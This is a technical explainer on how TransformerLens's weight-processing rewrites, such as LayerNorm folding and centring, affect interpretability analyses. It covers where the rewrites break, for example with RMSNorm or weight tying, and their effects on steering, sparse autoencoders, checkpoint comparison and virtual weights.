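Comparing whole attention distributions avoids the problem without any centring. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how injecting a concept into a model's activations changes its attention. The change in a score splits exactly into two terms:

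Δsⱼ = Δkⱼ · q′ + kⱼ · Δq

Here q′ is the query after the injection. The researchers removed one term at a time and measured the KL divergence between the attention distributions with and without it. Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change this divergence. Over the full context, removing the query term, kⱼ · Δq, had between 0.63 and 1.63 times the effect of removing the key term.

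### The rewrites in TransformerLens

TransformerLens can convert a model into an equivalent one with fewer flat components, and its older loader, HookedTransformer, does this by default. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, that keeps the original weights. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, users who want the old processing must call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The same analysis can therefore give different raw logits and activation norms under the two loaders.

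In the formulas below, A is a reading matrix with bias c, W is a writing matrix with bias b, and W_U is the unembedding matrix with average row w̄. P is the matrix that subtracts the mean, as before.

| Rewrite | Formula | Condition for unchanged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm's gain and bias into the next layer | A → A diag(γ), c → c + Aβ | Every layer that uses this LayerNorm's output is linear and receives the same change |
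| Centre the reading weights after folding | A → AP | The normalized vector always sums to zero |
| Centre the writing weights | W → PW, b → Pb, and each embedding e → Pe | Mean subtraction comes before every layer that reads the stream |
| Centre the unembedding | W_U → W_U − **1**w̄ᵀ, and subtract the mean from its bias | The logits go directly into a softmax |
| Fold the value biases | b_O → b_O + Σ W_O b_V over the heads, b_V → 0 | Each query's attention weights sum to 1 |

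After the first rewrite, LayerNorm only subtracts the mean and rescales. The new bias must use the original matrix A, before it is multiplied by the gain γ. With A = 3, γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer computes 3(2n + 1) = 6n + 3, where n is the normalized input. Using the multiplied matrix to compute the bias would incorrectly give 6n + 6.

Together, the default rewrites leave queries, keys, attention scores and MLP neuron activations unchanged in exact arithmetic. They remove the mean from the residual stream and the constant part from the value vectors, and they shift all the logits at each prediction by the same amount. The outputs of individual heads therefore change, but the total output of each attention layer changes only in its mean.

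TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends these rewrites for the logit lens and direct logit attribution, and warns that raw weights give wrong attributions. The warning applies to code that multiplies the stream by an unembedding row and ignores the normalization. The attribution formula given earlier includes P and γ explicitly, so it also works with raw weights. The page also says that centring the unembedding affects the logit lens's output, but it changes only the raw logits.

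### Where the rewrites fail

RMSNorm, soft-capping and weight tying each rule out or complicate some of the rewrites:

| Rewrite | With RMSNorm | With soft-capped output logits | With weight tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold gain and bias | Exact | Exact | The final normalization needs a separate unembedding |
| Centre reading weights | Changes the output | Exact | The unembedding needs a separate copy |
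| Centre writing weights | Changes the output | Exact | The embedding needs a separate copy |
| Centre the unembedding | Exact | Changes the output | The unembedding needs a separate copy |
| Fold value biases | Exact | Exact | Exact |

RMSNorm does not remove the mean, so centring either the writing or the reading weights changes the output. For example, a reading row of (1, 1, 1) gives about 2.45 when RMSNorm's input is (4, 1, 1), but centring turns the row into zeros, so it gives 0. The TransformerLens documentation therefore says to switch off bias folding and the centring of reading weights when folding RMSNorm. The gain can still be folded into the next matrix.

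If a model soft-caps its output logits, the current TransformerLens code prints a warning and leaves the unembedding uncentred. It also copies a tied unembedding before any processing, so centring does not alter the input embeddings.

Folding also depends on where the model applies normalization. OLMo 2, an open language model, normalizes the output of each attention and MLP layer instead of the input. Those outputs go directly into the residual stream, so the gain cannot be folded into a single next layer, and later layers read the stream without normalizing it. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a copy of the library's source code, disables both normalization folding and centring of the writing weights for this model. The code also skips normalization folding in mixture-of-experts models, although folding would in principle be exact there if the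 router and every expert received the same change.

Folding value biases into the output bias is exact only when a head's attention weights sum to 1. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models they sum to less than 1, so the folding is not exact, even though the TransformerLens code lists GPT-OSS among the architectures its processing supports. Users can switch the folding off or check its effect by comparing the model's log-probabilities before and after.

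The right way to check any of these rewrites is to compare log-probabilities before and after, which should agree up to rounding. Logits are unsuitable because centring the unembedding is supposed to change them. In mixture-of-experts models, however, a rounding error can change which expert runs, so small differences can grow. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for Mixtral, one such model, in half precision, and suggests skipping the rewrites to reduce these errors.

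### Patching, steering and activation norms

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation. If every later layer reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, a patch or steering vector that only shifts the stream along the all-ones vector has no effect on the output, whatever the inputs are.

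The flat component can also make a steering vector seem stronger than it is. The vector (3, 1, 2) has length 3.74, but its centred version, (1, −1, 0), has the same effect with a length of only 1.41. Experiments that compare steering vectors of equal length should therefore centre the vectors before rescaling them.

For an activation x with d entries and mean x̄, the squared length splits into two parts:

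|x|² = |Px|² + d x̄²

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so the mean component of the residual stream doesn't affect its output. Centring the weights that write to the residual stream removes this component, and the stream's norm is then exactly √d times the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. This is one precise sense in which centring makes residual-stream norms interpretable, as the TransformerLens documentation claims.

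Cosine similarity can change much more. The activations (11, 9, 10) and (9, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.987. Centring turns them into (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), whose similarity is −1. LayerNorm passes these opposite directions to later layers, so the raw similarity is misleading.

The effect is usually smaller in real residual streams. In GPT-2 XL, the average component along the all-ones vector is about 20% of the stream's length. This makes the stream about 2% longer than its centred version, and two vectors whose centred versions are at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.04. In Pythia-6.9B, the component is typically 2.8% of the length, which accounts for less than 0.1% of the squared length. Centring is still worthwhile because it takes almost no computation, but it would not substantially change most similarities in that model.

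### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to represent each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and researchers use these directions as candidate features. Training penalizes the squared difference between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. For activations from the residual stream of a LayerNorm model, part of this error has no effect:

|x − x̂|² = |P(x − x̂)|² + d(x̄ − x̂̄)²

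where x̂̄ is the mean of the reconstruction's entries. Suppose one autoencoder's error is (1, 1, 1) and another's is (1, −1, 0). Their squared errors are 3 and 2, but replacing the activation with the first reconstruction leaves the model's output unchanged, while the second reconstruction can change it. An autoencoder trained on raw activations may also spend some of its capacity reproducing the mean.

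Switching between raw and centred activations after training can cause a different problem. Centred activations never vary along the all-ones vector, so an autoencoder trained on them has no data on how its encoder should respond in that direction. If e is the encoder's weight vector for a feature, using raw activations with mean x̄ adds x̄ Σeᵢ to that feature's input. This could activate features unrelated to the text. Someone who trained an autoencoder on activations from HookedTransformer should therefore centre activations from TransformerBridge before passing them to it.

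### Comparing weights and checkpoints

Two weight matrices can look very different even though they do the same thing. For example, a writing matrix W₁ might have the columns (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) and write to a stream that every layer reads through LayerNorm. Adding 3 to every entry of the first column and subtracting 3 from every entry of the second gives W₂, with the columns (4, 2, 3) and (−3, −2, −4).

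For the input u = (1, 2), the matrices give

W₁u = (1, 1, −2) and W₂u = (−2, −2, −5)

These outputs differ by 3 in every entry, so LayerNorm removes the difference. The same is true for every input, although the size of the shift varies. But the sum of the products of matching entries is 4, and the lengths of the matrices, treated as lists of numbers, are 2 and √58. Their cosine similarity is therefore

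4 / (2√58) ≈ 0.26

Subtracting the mean from each column of W₂ gives back W₁, which raises the similarity to 1.

Large shifts can also make different matrices look similar. Adding the same shift to W₁ and −W₁ gives two matrices with a similarity of 0.86, although their outputs are exactly opposite after centring.

The mean to subtract from a writing matrix is taken over outputs, separately for each input. For a reading matrix with the gains folded in, it is taken over inputs, separately for each output. An untied unembedding in a LayerNorm model needs both corrections, because it reads a normalized vector and produces logits for a softmax. TransformerLens stores most matrices with inputs as rows and outputs as columns, the reverse of the convention here, so it is easy to average over the wrong dimension.

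The distance between two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) also includes the flat component. For an unembedding with V rows, the squared distance is the centred squared distance plus V|Δw̄|², where Δw̄ is the change in the average row. If the average row of an untied unembedding with GPT-2's vocabulary size changes by a vector of length 0.1 and nothing else changes, the distance is √50,257 × 0.1 ≈ 22.4. Adam can cause this kind of drift, so the weights may seem to be changing quickly when the model's predictions hardly change.

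Translation symmetries are less of a problem when averaging two checkpoints. Shifting one checkpoint by αv along a translation symmetry shifts the average by αv/2, which leaves the average's loss unchanged. However, averaging two equivalent networks whose neurons are in different orders can produce a network that performs badly.

### Weights that connect two layers

Elhage and colleagues study how one layer communicates with a later one by multiplying the first layer's writing weights by the second layer's reading weights. They call the products "virtual weights". In a LayerNorm model, the product of a reading vector a and a writing vector w should be aᵀPw, with the gains folded into a. The raw product also contains d times the product of the two means:

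a · w = aᵀPw + d ā w̄

In this formula, ā and w̄ are the means of the entries of a and w. If a = (2, 1, 0) and w = (1, 1, 1), the raw product is 3, which suggests a strong connection, but what w writes has no effect on the later layer. Centring either vector gives the correct product, 0.

The same correction applies within a single MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues observed that some neurons have very negative cosine similarities between their input and output weights, and suggested that these neurons may delete information from the residual stream. One should centre both vectors before computing these similarities, because the flat component affects their lengths as well as their dot product.

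### What centring leaves undetermined

Centring removes ambiguities due to translation, but the remaining numbers are still not meaningful individually. One reason is that a component can affect predictions by changing LayerNorm's divisor, as entropy neurons do. Menary and colleagues changed the lengths of vectors by up to 10% in the attention layers of models trained to do addition, and attention moved to a different token about 1% of the time. Researchers often treat the divisor as fixed when they assign credit to components. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes this as an imperfect approximation and instead uses fine-tuning to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 models of all four sizes.

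The choice of coordinates is also partly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, does not change the model's behaviour. This holds for their simplified models without LayerNorm. In a LayerNorm model with the gains folded in, it holds for rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged. A single entry of a centred activation is therefore not necessarily more meaningful than a mixture of the entries.

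*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) also proves that queries and keys have a multiplicative symmetry, so they can change in even more ways without affecting the scores. Consider the keys (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0), which average to zero and the first two of which are at right angles. Multiplying every query by diag(10, 0.1) and every key by diag(0.1, 10) preserves all the scores and keeps the keys centred, but the first two keys become (0.1, 10) and (0.1, −10), with a cosine similarity of −0.9998.

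TransformerLens has an experimental option, off by default, that chooses standard coordinates for each head by applying a singular value decomposition to the product of its query and key matrices. This can make two copies of the same head easier to compare, but the singular vectors are chosen to be orthogonal, so they need not correspond to separate concepts.
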